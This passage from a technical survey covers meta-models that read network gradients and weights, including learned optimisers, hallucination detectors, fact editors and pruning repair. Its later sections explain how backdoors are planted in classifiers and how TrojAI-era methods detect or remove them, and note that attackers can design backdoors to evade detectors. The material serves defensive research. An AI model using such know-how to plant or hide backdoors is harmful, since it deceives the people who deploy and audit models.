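|---|---|---|---|---|
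| 1 and 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 10, −10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Both averages are zero, although the largest safe step is a hundred times smaller for the second batch. The separate gradients distinguish the two cases. Their mean square equals the curvature exactly only because every error here has size 1. The general link is the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[∇log p(y|x) · ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ],

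where p(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y, and the expectation runs over inputs x and answers drawn from the model's own predictions. Each diagonal entry is the expected squared gradient for one weight, and measures how sensitive the predictions are to that weight. Some training methods multiply the gradient by the inverse of F to choose better steps. Some pruning methods score each weight by its square times its diagonal entry, and remove the weights with the lowest scores. Gelberg and colleagues proved that the average gradient alone does not determine such quantities.

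### The parts of GradMetaNet

GradMetaNet, the architecture of Gelberg and colleagues, therefore takes a whole set of gradients. Its input is a table with one row per example, one column per neuron and two numbers in each cell. The table passes through five stages:

1. **Labels.** Each hidden neuron receives a code for its layer, and each input and output neuron a code of its own. The later stages can then treat all the neurons as one unordered collection.
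2. **Mixing across examples and neurons.** Each cell combines its own numbers with summaries of its row, its column and the whole table. The simplest equivariant layer for weight matrices works in the same way.
3. **Pooling.** The model adds up each neuron's features over the examples, along with a total over all neurons and examples. The order of the examples no longer matters.
4. **Mixing across neurons.** Each neuron combines its pooled features with a summary of all the others.
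5. **Output.** For each weight, a small network takes the features of the two neurons that the weight connects and returns one number. The result has the shape of the base network's weights. If the task calls for a single number, an invariant readout replaces this stage.

Simple nonlinear functions sit between the mixing layers. They must come before pooling, because summing the raw signals first would let positive and negative values cancel, as in the average gradients above.

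The symmetry is easier to handle in this table than in weight space, because reordering a hidden layer's neurons moves only that layer's columns. In weight space, the same reordering moves the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next. Gelberg and colleagues proved that GradMetaNet can approximate any continuous function of a set of gradients that respects the symmetries. The proof excludes cases in which two neurons have identical activations and error signals, which should be very rare in practice. A variant called GradMetaNet++, which replaces the sums with attention, is often more accurate, but the computation attention requires limits its use on large networks.

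In the first experiment, the meta-models had to predict the diagonal of F for small, randomly initialised networks with one input and one output. The correct values came from 1,024 inputs, but the meta-models received gradients for only 128. The baselines included earlier equivariant meta-models, given either the average gradient or all 128 gradients in full, and versions of GradMetaNet that ignored one of the symmetries. Another baseline estimated the diagonal directly from the 128 gradients, without any learning. GradMetaNet improved on this direct estimate by 13.7% and GradMetaNet++ by 26.3%. Every other meta-model did worse than the direct estimate. This is good evidence for the design, but the networks were untrained and far smaller than those for which curvature estimates would be valuable.

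In the second experiment, meta-models edited the weights of networks that each store one image, to make a digit thicker or increase the contrast of a small photograph. Gelberg and colleagues added GradMetaNet's output to the input of three existing meta-models that read weights. For comparison, they replaced this output with the base network's activations at random points of the image ("probing"). The table gives the mean squared error of the edited images, in units of 0.01 for digits and 0.001 for photographs.

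| Meta-model and task | Weights only | With probing | With GradMetaNet | With GradMetaNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navon's equivariant layers, digits | 2.29 | 2.36 | 2.28 | 1.95 |
| Neural graphs, digits | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| ScaleGMN, digits | 1.99 | 1.92 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| Navon's equivariant layers, photographs | 5.57 | 4.22 | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| Neural graphs, photographs | 5.09 | 3.81 | 3.65 | 2.99 |
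| ScaleGMN, photographs | 5.23 | 3.87 | 3.69 | 3.00 |

The gains are large, but the comparison favours gradients because the loss used to compute them measured the distance between the stored image and the desired edited image. The gradients therefore contained information about the correct result that the other inputs lacked. The desired image is easy to compute for thickening or contrast edits, but this kind of gradient would not be available for an edit whose result can't be computed in advance.

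### Learned optimisers

The oldest use of gradients as input is in training. A hand-designed optimiser such as Adam turns gradients into weight changes with a fixed formula. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network.

In a common version, which Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, use as one of their starting points, the small network f receives a few numbers about one weight, such as its current gradient and running averages. It returns a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight changes by

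θ ← θ − λ₁·d·exp(λ₂·m),

with λ₁ and λ₂ usually fixed at 0.001. The same f serves every weight, so it can train a network of any size, and the order of the neurons makes no difference.

Fitting f is called meta-training. The developer lets f train many sample networks and adjusts its parameters φ to minimise the sum of their losses over all N steps,

min over φ of E[Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ; φ)],

where the expectation runs over a collection of tasks. Backpropagating through thousands of successive updates tends to produce gradients that explode or vanish. Developers therefore often shift φ slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, and compare the resulting losses. A refinement called persistent evolution strategies does this in short segments, so that φ can improve many times within one training run.

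*Reactive Optimizers* (2026) traces the idea to Schmidhuber's self-referential learning systems of 1987 and to networks that controlled another network's weight changes in 1992. Andrychowicz and colleagues started the modern line of work in 2016 with recurrent networks that produced weight updates. In 2022, Metz and colleagues scaled this up with VeLO, meta-trained on thousands of tasks. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that the meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. VeLO beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks and needed no tuning, but it lost this advantage on networks with more than about 600 million weights.

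### Training networks unlike the practice ones

Learned optimisers have a harder generalisation problem than accuracy predictors, because their outputs determine their later inputs. A poor update leaves the base network in an unusual state, so its next gradients are unusual too, and the errors accumulate. A real training run can also be far longer than any run in meta-training.

Moudgil and colleagues addressed this with an optimiser, Celo2, that leaves less to be learned. Meta-training it took only 4.5 GPU-hours, on four tiny tasks with 8×8-pixel images. Celo2 rescales every update to a standard size, and the user chooses the step size. For weight matrices, it also makes the update approximately orthogonal, as the hand-designed optimiser Muon does, so that a few directions don't dominate. Biases and other one-dimensional parameters get the standard update from AdamW, a variant of Adam.

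Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times the size of its practice networks, and did better than both VeLO and a tuned AdamW. It also trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest practice run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. Its results come partly from two borrowed parts, orthogonal updates and AdamW. A version without them still trained a 124-million-weight language model stably, but adding them improved the result.

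Huang and colleagues changed the practice runs instead. Meta-training normally starts each run from random weights, so f gets most of its practice on the early steps, which it soon masters. Their method, ELO, saves the state at which a run reached its lowest loss and begins 80% of later runs from a saved state. Used alone, this made meta-training unstable. They therefore had f first imitate a hand-designed optimiser, and gradually shifted the objective to lowering the loss. Meta-training still took under seven GPU-hours. These are the accuracies of image classifiers that each optimiser trained on ImageNet:

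| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple per-weight network | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Same, with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

With ELO, the simple network went from failing on the transformer to being competitive. The best learned optimiser beat AdamW on both architectures, though by only 0.3 points on the ResNet. Celo2 with ELO also reached a lower loss than Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million weights. Muon was ahead at 1.3 billion weights, so the results do not yet give developers of very large language models a good reason to switch. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers transfer across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones, and suspect that much larger meta-training would help.

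All of these optimisers take averaged gradients. Gelberg and colleagues tested whether separate ones help, by adding GradMetaNet's output to two kinds of learned optimiser. One treats each weight separately, and the other uses equivariant layers. The update is

θ ← θ + α(v + β·F(θ, ∇, …)),

where v is a running average of past gradients, F is now the learned network, and α and β are learned too. The table shows how many times fewer steps each optimiser needed than a tuned Adam to reach Adam's best test loss.

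| Task | Per-weight | Same, with GradMetaNet | Equivariant | Same, with GradMetaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.32 | 4.63 | 2.64 | 4.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 1.58 | 2.85 |
| Small language model | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.82 |

GradMetaNet helped in all eight comparisons. The saving in time would be smaller than the saving in steps shown in the table, because each step takes longer when another network has to process every example's gradient.

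Other recent work keeps the learned part small or restricts its domain. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) presents an optimiser with 37,389 parameters that combines gradients from different stages of a run. It was trained on networks with fewer than 10,000 weights and tested on language models, vision transformers and graph networks. Adam and the other baselines ran with default settings, so the comparison is a fair test of convenience but easier to win than one against tuned optimisers. *PDE-State Conditioning for Learned Optimization Using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) presents an optimiser for networks that solve differential equations. It rescales Adam's step and adds a learned correction, so it reduces to Adam when the learned outputs are zero.

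*Reactive Optimizers* describes a new alternative to learned optimisers, in which a general-purpose AI agent inspects a training run and rewrites the optimiser's code during the run. This requires no meta-training, and the resulting update rule is ordinary code that a person can read.

### Predicting whether an answer is wrong

A gradient can also help predict whether the base network will answer a question correctly. The correct answer isn't known in advance, so the loss needs another target. Grad Detect, described earlier, uses stock replies such as "Sure". Kamat and colleagues take gradients for only one weight matrix in each layer, the feed-forward block's output matrix, whose result is added to the residual stream.

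Grad Detect was compared with six alternatives on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, using eleven language models with between 1 and 12 billion weights.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | the model's own verdict on its answer | 0.52–0.57 |
| Perplexity | probability of the whole answer | 0.57–0.63 |
| Self-consistency | agreement among 5 answers | 0.61–0.68 |
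| Activation probe | activations in the last layer | 0.69–0.77 |
| Confidence | the highest output probability | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | spread of meanings among 10 answers | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | gradients | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | gradients | 0.81–0.86 |

Grad Detect beat the model's own confidence by 0.07 or 0.08 on every model. It roughly doubles the time needed for an answer, or increases it by half when it uses only the last five layers. Semantic entropy takes about ten times as long as a single answer. Grad Detect predicted whether a model would decline to answer with 94% to 99% accuracy, but its accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones was only 71% to 78%.

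The advantage over activations is less certain. Kamat and colleagues write that their activation probe outperforms all methods based on outputs, but by AUROC it did worse than plain confidence on all eleven models. The probe used only the last layer, and the probes of middle layers mentioned earlier scored above 0.9 on another benchmark, so a stronger probe might close the gap.

The gradients may also mostly reflect the question. Grad Detect computes them before any answer exists, so a right and a wrong answer sampled for the same question would get the same score. Kamat and colleagues emphasise that the last five layers retain 98–99% of the full accuracy, but the first five retain 96–97%. The information is therefore spread through the network, and Grad Detect may plausibly be recognising kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong. That would be useful for deciding when to look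 something up, but not for choosing between candidate answers.

The strongest competitor that examines the answer itself is CHARM (Frasca, Bar-Shalom et al., 2025, *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*), which uses neither weights nor gradients. It takes the attention scores from the processing of a question and its answer and builds a graph with one node per token. An edge joins two tokens if one attends strongly enough to the other, and stores the attention scores from every head in every layer. The nodes can also store activations. A graph neural network then scores either each token or the whole answer.

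The tests used two language models with 7 billion weights. On the first two datasets, the task was to find the individual tokens of an answer or summary that the supplied document did not support. On the others, it was to flag whole answers as wrong. These are the AUROC values:

| Dataset | Output probabilities | Best activation probe | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
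| Questions about documents | 0.498 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| News summaries | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Film facts | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Arithmetic | 0.545 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

On every dataset, the better of CHARM's two versions beat the best activation probe, but only by 0.01 to 0.04, and which version was better varied by dataset. The margin over output probabilities is much larger, and it depends on how confidence is measured. In the TriviaQA tests, the highest output probability was far better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probability of the whole answer. A large gain over a confidence baseline may therefore only reflect a poor choice of baseline.

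Frasca and colleagues also trained CHARM on one of the two document-based datasets and tested it on the other. AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.641 on the summaries and from 0.748 to 0.655 on the questions. On the summaries, a simpler detector, which compares attention to the document with attention to the answer so far, did better, at 0.686. Such a detector will probably lose much of its accuracy on a new task until it is trained on labelled examples from that task.

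### Gradients of networks that may have a backdoor

Gradients might expose a backdoor like the dormant neuron from the opening section, but only on an input that activates the neuron. It had an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −100 and an outgoing weight of 50. At x = 2 it is off, and the gradients for all three parameters are zero. At x = 102 it is on, and the gradient for its incoming weight is 50 × 102 = 5,100 times the error signal at the output. For the network's ordinary active neuron, the same gradient is 3 × 102 = 306 times the error signal.

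*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from the research institute SRI tried this in TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors. The team computed each network's gradients on a set of inputs meant to contain triggers, and summarised every layer's gradient in histograms of its entries and eigenvalues. A meta-model that ignores the order of the inputs and layers then classified the network as clean or backdoored. The table compares the meta-model's AUROC with the same team's results from histograms of the weights alone.

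| Networks | Weights | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Classifiers of PDF files, December 2022 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | – | 0.51 |

On the PDF classifiers, a meta-model that read the raw weights instead of histograms reached 0.80, so better processing of the weights could account for part of the gap. The gradient method still scored higher, but it used triggered inputs, which the weight-based methods did not need.

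The gradient-based meta-model did no better than guessing on the object detectors. Reese and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The inputs may not have activated any trigger, or the triggers in that round may have been too varied to affect the gradients consistently. In the same round, a meta-model that used only how the detectors misclassified objects in triggered inputs reached 0.76. If the team used the same inputs for both methods, some of them must have caused informative misclassifications, and the failure would be due more to the gradient histograms or the variety of triggers than to the inputs.

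## Editing and repairing networks

A meta-model can also edit the network it reads. It outputs a weight change Δθ instead of a score, and the edited network has weights θ′ = θ + Δθ. As with a hypernetwork, the developer trains the meta-model by backpropagating the edited network's loss to it, so training doesn't require examples of correct Δθ.

When the aim is to correct one answer and leave the rest alone, the loss usually has two parts,

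L = c·L_edit + L_loc.

L_edit is low if the edited network gives the new answer. L_loc is low if the edited network's outputs on unrelated inputs match those of the original network. The constant c sets the balance between the two losses.

The second part matters because corrections tend to spread. In the two-neuron network f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x), suppose again that the output at x = 2 should be 5 instead of 6. The gradient there is (12, 0, 4, 0), and one step of size 0.0127 against it fixes the answer:

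| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

The step lowers the output for every positive input by a sixth and doesn't change the output for negative inputs. A developer who checked for side effects only on negative inputs would find none. No other setting of these four weights could change the output for just one positive input, because without biases the output for positive inputs is always a fixed multiple of x. A language model with billions of weights has far more ways to change one answer separately, and an editor has to learn which weight changes do this.

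### Correcting one fact

Most work on learned editing concerns facts stored in language models. A model trained some years ago may name the wrong prime minister, and retraining it to correct one fact would be too expensive. A simpler option is to fine-tune it on the corrected answer alone. De Cao, Aziz and Titov trained a meta-model, KnowledgeEditor, to make the correction in a single update (*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, 2021).

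KnowledgeEditor receives the question, the old answer and the new answer as text, along with the gradient of the loss on the new answer. For each weight matrix W it outputs

ΔW = s·(A ⊙ ∇W + B),

where ∇W is the gradient for that matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The number s, between 0 and 1, can switch the update off, A rescales the gradient, and B adds a shift of its own. To keep the meta-model small, A and B are outer products of short predicted vectors. A version that did not receive the gradient learned far too slowly.

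De Cao and colleagues limited side effects with a constraint rather than a penalty. They trained the editor to minimise the loss on the new answer while keeping the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new outputs on other inputs below a margin m. Whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of the corrections, they multiplied m by 0.8, so the constraint tightened during training.

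The table gives their results for a small question-answering model, BART. All figures are percentages, and the paraphrases are questions that people had reworded.

| Method | New answer given | New answer on paraphrases | Other answers unchanged | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 98.8 | 67.6 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.7 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.4 |
| Editor with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 99.2 | 46.7 | 9.2 |
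| KnowledgeEditor | 94.7 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 0.1 |
| KnowledgeEditor trained on paraphrases | 94.1 | 94.5 | 98.6 | 0.2 |

Fine-tuning every layer changed a third of the model's other answers but reduced its accuracy by only 4.5%. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy, so most of the side effects may not show up in accuracy alone. The editor in the third row had to keep the weights, rather than the outputs, close to the originals. It did the most damage, which fits the earlier point that the distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how much their functions differ.

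Fine-tuning only the first layer is a reasonable alternative to KnowledgeEditor. It did worse on a fact-checking model, where it preserved 99.4% of other predictions but carried the correction over to only 42% of paraphrases. KnowledgeEditor trained on paraphrases carried the correction over to 95% of them and preserved 98.6% of other predictions.

### How MEND edits a model

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, a meta-model designed to edit larger models. MEND needs no text encoder because it works from the gradient alone. It reads and writes each token's gradient as the two short lists described in the previous section: a layer's inputs and its error signals.

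An edit takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the question, and store the input u that reaches each editable matrix W.
2. Compute the loss on the new answer, and backpropagate it to get the error signal δ at each matrix's output.
3. Feed u and δ to a small editor network, which returns altered lists ũ and δ̃.
4. Replace W with W − α·δ̃ũᵀ, where α is a learned step size for that layer.

For an answer of several tokens, MEND transforms each token's pair of lists and adds up the results. The editor network initially returns its input unchanged, so an edit before training is one ordinary gradient step, which training then adjusts. On a small text generator, success fell from 86% to 27% without this starting point.

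The training loss has the two parts described above. L_edit is the negative log-probability of the new answer to a reworded question, L_loc is the KL divergence on a random unrelated input, and c is 0.1. The editor has to learn updates that also work for paraphrases, because the gradient it reads comes from the original wording while the loss uses the reworded question. Training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for a model with over 10 billion weights.

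The table shows success rates over the original and reworded inputs. For the two GPT models, which had to continue a passage with a given text, it also shows how much the edit raised perplexity on other text. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

| Method | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | Rise in perplexity | GPT-J, 6 billion | Rise in perplexity | T5-XL, 2.8 billion | T5-XXL, 11 billion |
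|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55% | 0.195 | 80% | 0.125 | 58% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40% | 0.026 | 36% | 0.109 | 55% | 85% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0% | 0.137 | 1% | 0.068 | 3% | 4% |
| MEND | 81% | 0.057 | 88% | 0.031 | 88% | 89% |

KnowledgeEditor failed completely at this scale. MEND was the most successful method on all four models, and its advantage was clearest in text generation. On the largest model, it beat fine-tuning by only two points, and both methods caused a negligible loss of accuracy on other questions.

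Averages over random inputs are also a poor measure of how an edit affects closely related facts. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, MEND corrected the name of Mexico's president, but the edited model then gave the same name for the vice president. A randomly chosen unrelated question would almost never reveal such an error.

MEND was also fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds. ROME, which computes each update by optimisation and matrix algebra instead of using a trained editor, took more than 12 hours.

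### When edits accumulate

MEND can apply several corrections at once by adding their updates, but the updates interfere with each other. Mitchell and colleagues found that success on BART fell from 98% for one correction to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125, even though they trained MEND for each batch size.

A worse problem is that learned editors tend to fail after about 100 successive edits, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*. Gelberg and colleagues point out that KnowledgeEditor and MEND process the gradients of one fixed model. These editors therefore avoid the problem of neuron order, but every edit moves the model further from the one whose gradients they were trained on.

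Li and colleagues therefore trained their editor, RLEdit, on whole sequences. In each round of training, the editor applies a series of corrections to the same model. After the t-th correction, the loss is

Lₜ = Σᵢ μᵗ⁻ⁱ·(L_edit,ᵢ + λ·L_loc,ᵢ) + η·‖Δₜ‖²,

where the sum runs over the current correction and the previous k. The factor μ gives older corrections less weight, λ sets the importance of unrelated inputs, and the last term discourages large updates. L_loc compares the edited model with the original one, so small deviations cannot build up unnoticed. At the end of the sequence, the developer adds up the losses and adjusts the editor once. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the editor as the agent and the negative loss as its reward, though they train it by ordinary backpropagation.

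The test used 8,000 corrections from the question-answering dataset zsRE, in 400 batches of 20, and the models were scored only after the last batch. The columns give success on the corrected questions and the score on unrelated ones.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: corrected | Llama-3-8B: unrelated | Mistral-7B: corrected | Mistral-7B: unrelated | Seconds per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.1% | 8.3% | 32.8% | 42.2% | 0.34 |
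| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.97 |
| MEND, retrained before each edit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.93 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8% | 29.1% | 0% | 0% | 6.18 |
| RLEdit | 89.4% | 44.8% | 71.1% | 27.4% | 0.22 |

MEND destroyed both models, even when Li and colleagues retrained it before each edit, so an out-of-date editor doesn't fully explain the failure. MEND was trained to make each update succeed on its own, and nothing in its loss protected earlier corrections. AlphaEdit, which calculates its updates by matrix algebra, nearly matched RLEdit on Llama but failed on Mistral. Fine-tuning damaged Mistral's answers to unrelated questions less than RLEdit did, but fewer than half as many of its corrections lasted.

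Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, added a second meta-model that decides which layers to change. It reads the gradients of all the candidate layers for a correction and scores each layer, and the editor then updates only the highest-scoring half. During training, the second meta-model receives a reward for doing better than an edit to all the candidate layers would. They also made the test harder by applying the 8,000 corrections one at a time. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on zsRE:

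| Method | Corrected questions | Unrelated questions | Earliest corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 36.6% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.2% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| RLEdit | 81.4% | 42.7% | 70.7% |
| Random layers | 80.1% | 33.6% | 68.0% |
| HiEdit | 82.1% | 48.4% | 75.2% |

Corrections worked almost as well with randomly chosen layers, but choosing layers well did protect other answers. The choices were not very specific to each fact, since one layer was among those selected in over 88% of cases.

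On the unrelated questions, the model scored 38.6% before any editing, so this column measures whether answers are correct, not whether they stayed the same. HiEdit raised the score by ten points, probably because thousands of edits in the same format teach the model the benchmark's answer format. Mitchell and colleagues had suspected something similar with the T5 models. The improvement is welcome, but it is still a side effect and could mask harm to other answers.

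The choice of success measure can matter even more. On CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, the usual score shortens the old and new answers to the same length before comparing them. By that score, fine-tuning and HiEdit were nearly equal on Llama after 8,000 edits, at 65% and 67%. When Wang and colleagues required every token of the new answer to be the model's top prediction, fine-tuning fell to 0.3% and HiEdit, the best of these editors, to 32%. HiEdit also damaged other knowledge, halving the strict score on unrelated prompts from 22% to 11%.

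Both teams also ran standard language-understanding tests. Li and colleagues found that a Llama model performed about as well after 3,000 corrections with RLEdit as before, and Wang and colleagues report that HiEdit preserved these abilities through 20,000 corrections. Such tests can detect general collapse, but they don't show whether the model draws the right conclusions from a new fact. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test questions that require combining several facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists two benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, that test whether a correction carries over to related facts. It also cites evidence that edits work less well when users ask natural questions and the model answers freely.

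Fine-tuning does very poorly in the sequential tests, but there it has to handle corrections as they arrive. A developer who already has 8,000 corrections could mix them with ordinary training data and fine-tune on everything together. Neither team tested this option. The developer could also store corrections outside the weights. Mitchell and colleagues found that a simple cache of edits did well on question answering and fact-checking but generally failed at text generation.

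MEND's basic scheme remains in use. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that interpret medical images and measures side effects with three unrelated inputs per edit. Other editing methods have moved away from reading gradients. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) trains a network to replace a model's internal representation of a person or thing while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. *UltraEdit* (2025) presents a method that needs no trained editor.

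### Repairing a pruned network

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting many of its weights to zero, which usually lowers its accuracy. Developers normally recover the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the remaining weights. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained their hierarchical graph metanetwork to recover it in one pass instead.

The networks to be repaired are ResNet-18 image classifiers that were pruned by removing their smallest weights. The meta-model first reads the pruned network, then passes information between the network's layers using a small graph of those layers. It copies the result back to the individual neurons and combines it with the details from the first stage. It then outputs a small correction for every remaining weight and leaves the pruned weights at zero. Each repair takes 60 milliseconds.

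Unlike a factual edit, a repair has no single target answer. The objective is for the repaired network to behave like the original everywhere,

min E[d(f_θ(x), f_θ′(x))],

where d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence, and x is an image that the original network did not see in training. The loss needs images but no labels. Once the meta-model is trained, a repair needs neither.

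For comparison, the team fine-tuned 1,200 pruned test networks with the same objective, in batches of 128 training images. They counted how many steps it took to match the accuracy of the one-pass repair:

| Weights remaining | Fine-tuning steps to match | Images processed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 10 | 1,280 |
| 50% | about 50 | 6,400 |
| 20% | about 200 | 25,600 |

Even 200 training steps cover only about half of CIFAR-10's training images. A developer who has the images could soon outperform the meta-model by training on them, and training the meta-model takes thousands of network checkpoints. The repair is most useful as a starting point after heavy pruning. With 20% of the weights left, after 1,500 further training steps, networks that started from the repaired weights had lost half as much accuracy as those that started from the pruned weights. With milder pruning, both reached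 the same accuracy.

The meta-model needs no images at repair time, but this advantage is also limited. All the networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the meta-model learned from how such networks respond to those images. The experiment does not show that it could repair a network trained for another task whose data nobody has.

Side effects here are any remaining differences between the repaired network and the original. The team measured them as lost accuracy and as divergence between the two networks' outputs. Fine-tuning took about 15, 100 and 200 steps to match the repair on divergence, so with half the weights remaining, the repair looks better on divergence than on accuracy.

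### Removing a backdoor

Repair is harder when nobody knows which inputs cause the fault. Fine-tuning on clean examples may not help. For example, the dormant neuron from the opening section has zero gradients on ordinary inputs, so fine-tuning leaves it unchanged unless weight decay shrinks it.

In its second phase, the TrojAI programme worked on removing backdoors. One result was Tele-LoRA, which predicts a corrective LoRA adapter for a language model. It takes the model's activations as input, so it falls outside a strict definition of meta-models that read weights or gradients. It has only about 30,000 learned parameters, less than half as many as a rank-8 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A generator that small has to reuse the same rule at many places in a model, so it can also be applied to models of other sizes, as its developers did.

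Testing a repair of this kind means measuring how often the trigger still works and how well the model performs when the trigger is absent. The first measurement is only as good as the testers' knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that the programme's methods can reduce the threat, but that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. Even after a repair, defenders cannot be certain that a model is free of backdoors.

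### Forecasting weights during training

NiNo, which Knyazev and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a graph metanetwork that forecasts the future weights of a network still in training. It replaces the current weights with the forecast, so that training can skip some steps. NiNo estimates where the existing optimiser would have taken the weights, whereas a learned optimiser replaces the rule for each step.

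According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, the largest network NiNo trained on was a language model with about 1.6 million weights, and the largest it was tested on had about 111 million. At that size, NiNo could use only a 5% sample of the graph's edges, and each forecast took more than 10 seconds. A forecast saves time only if the optimiser would have taken longer to make the same progress. Side effects are easier to catch than in factual editing because a bad forecast raises the loss on the training task itself. The developer can then return to the saved weights.

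## Detecting backdoors from weights

Nobody will repair a backdoor they don't suspect, and ordinary testing is unlikely to make anyone suspect one. If inserting a backdoor changes the weights in a recognisable way, a meta-model can detect the backdoor without running the network or knowing the trigger.

### A trace in the last layer

An attacker typically inserts a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and labelling them all as one class, the target class. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) explains why this should leave a trace in the last layer of an image classifier.

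The last layer has one row of weights Wᵢ for each class i. It receives a list of features z from the layer before, and the score of class i is Wᵢ·z. When the network trains on an image, each row changes by

ΔWᵢ = η·(yᵢ − pᵢ)·z,

where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. Features that come from a ReLU are never negative. Each image therefore raises the weights in the row of its labelled class and lowers those in the other rows.

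Suppose a picture of a dog contains the trigger and is labeled "cat". Its features are (2, 1), the learning rate is 0.1, and the network gives probabilities of 0.1 to cat, 0.8 to dog and 0.1 to horse. The cat row gains 0.1 × 0.9 × (2, 1) = (0.18, 0.09), while the dog row loses (0.16, 0.08) and the horse row loses (0.02, 0.01). Only pictures of cats add to the cat row in a clean network, but in a backdoored one, so do pictures of anything else that contain the trigger. The cat row's average weight should therefore end up unusually high.

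Fields and colleagues turned this into a test. They average each row and compute

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest).

For five classes with averages of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.06, Q is 0.05/0.08, or about 0.63. A standard table gives the threshold above which Q marks an outlier. For eight classes, the threshold is 0.468 at 90% confidence.

They tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks. For triggers that were small coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that applied a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the test missed 2% of the networks with these triggers according to the paper's text, but 16% according to its table. The test also missed the backdoor in an age classifier whose target row had started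 with an unusually low average. The attack raised that average, but not enough to make it stand out.

A larger trial in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had less encouraging results for a detector that likewise looks for an unusually large average weight in the last layer. The detector caught 58% of 1,350 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 16% of 232 clean ones. Its results depended heavily on the architecture. For patch triggers, it caught at least 97% of backdoored ResNet-18 networks, at most 45% of VGG-16 networks and no PreactResNet-18 networks.

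Their own detector, HTell, feeds random numbers into the last layer in place of features and checks whether one class receives unusually high probabilities. It caught 99% of 4,850 backdoored networks with 2% false alarms, in about 13 milliseconds each. For many architectures, the random numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average score of a class is then half the sum of its weights, plus its bias, which is close to what Fields and colleagues measure. For other architectures, HTell draws numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. Positive and negative inputs then cancel on average, but a class with large weights still stands out because its scores vary more. This may be why HTell works where the average weight is uninformative. However, Yu and colleagues needed 570 other networks to choose settings for each architecture.

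An attacker who knows how a detector works can build some backdoors to resist it.

### Learning the difference from examples

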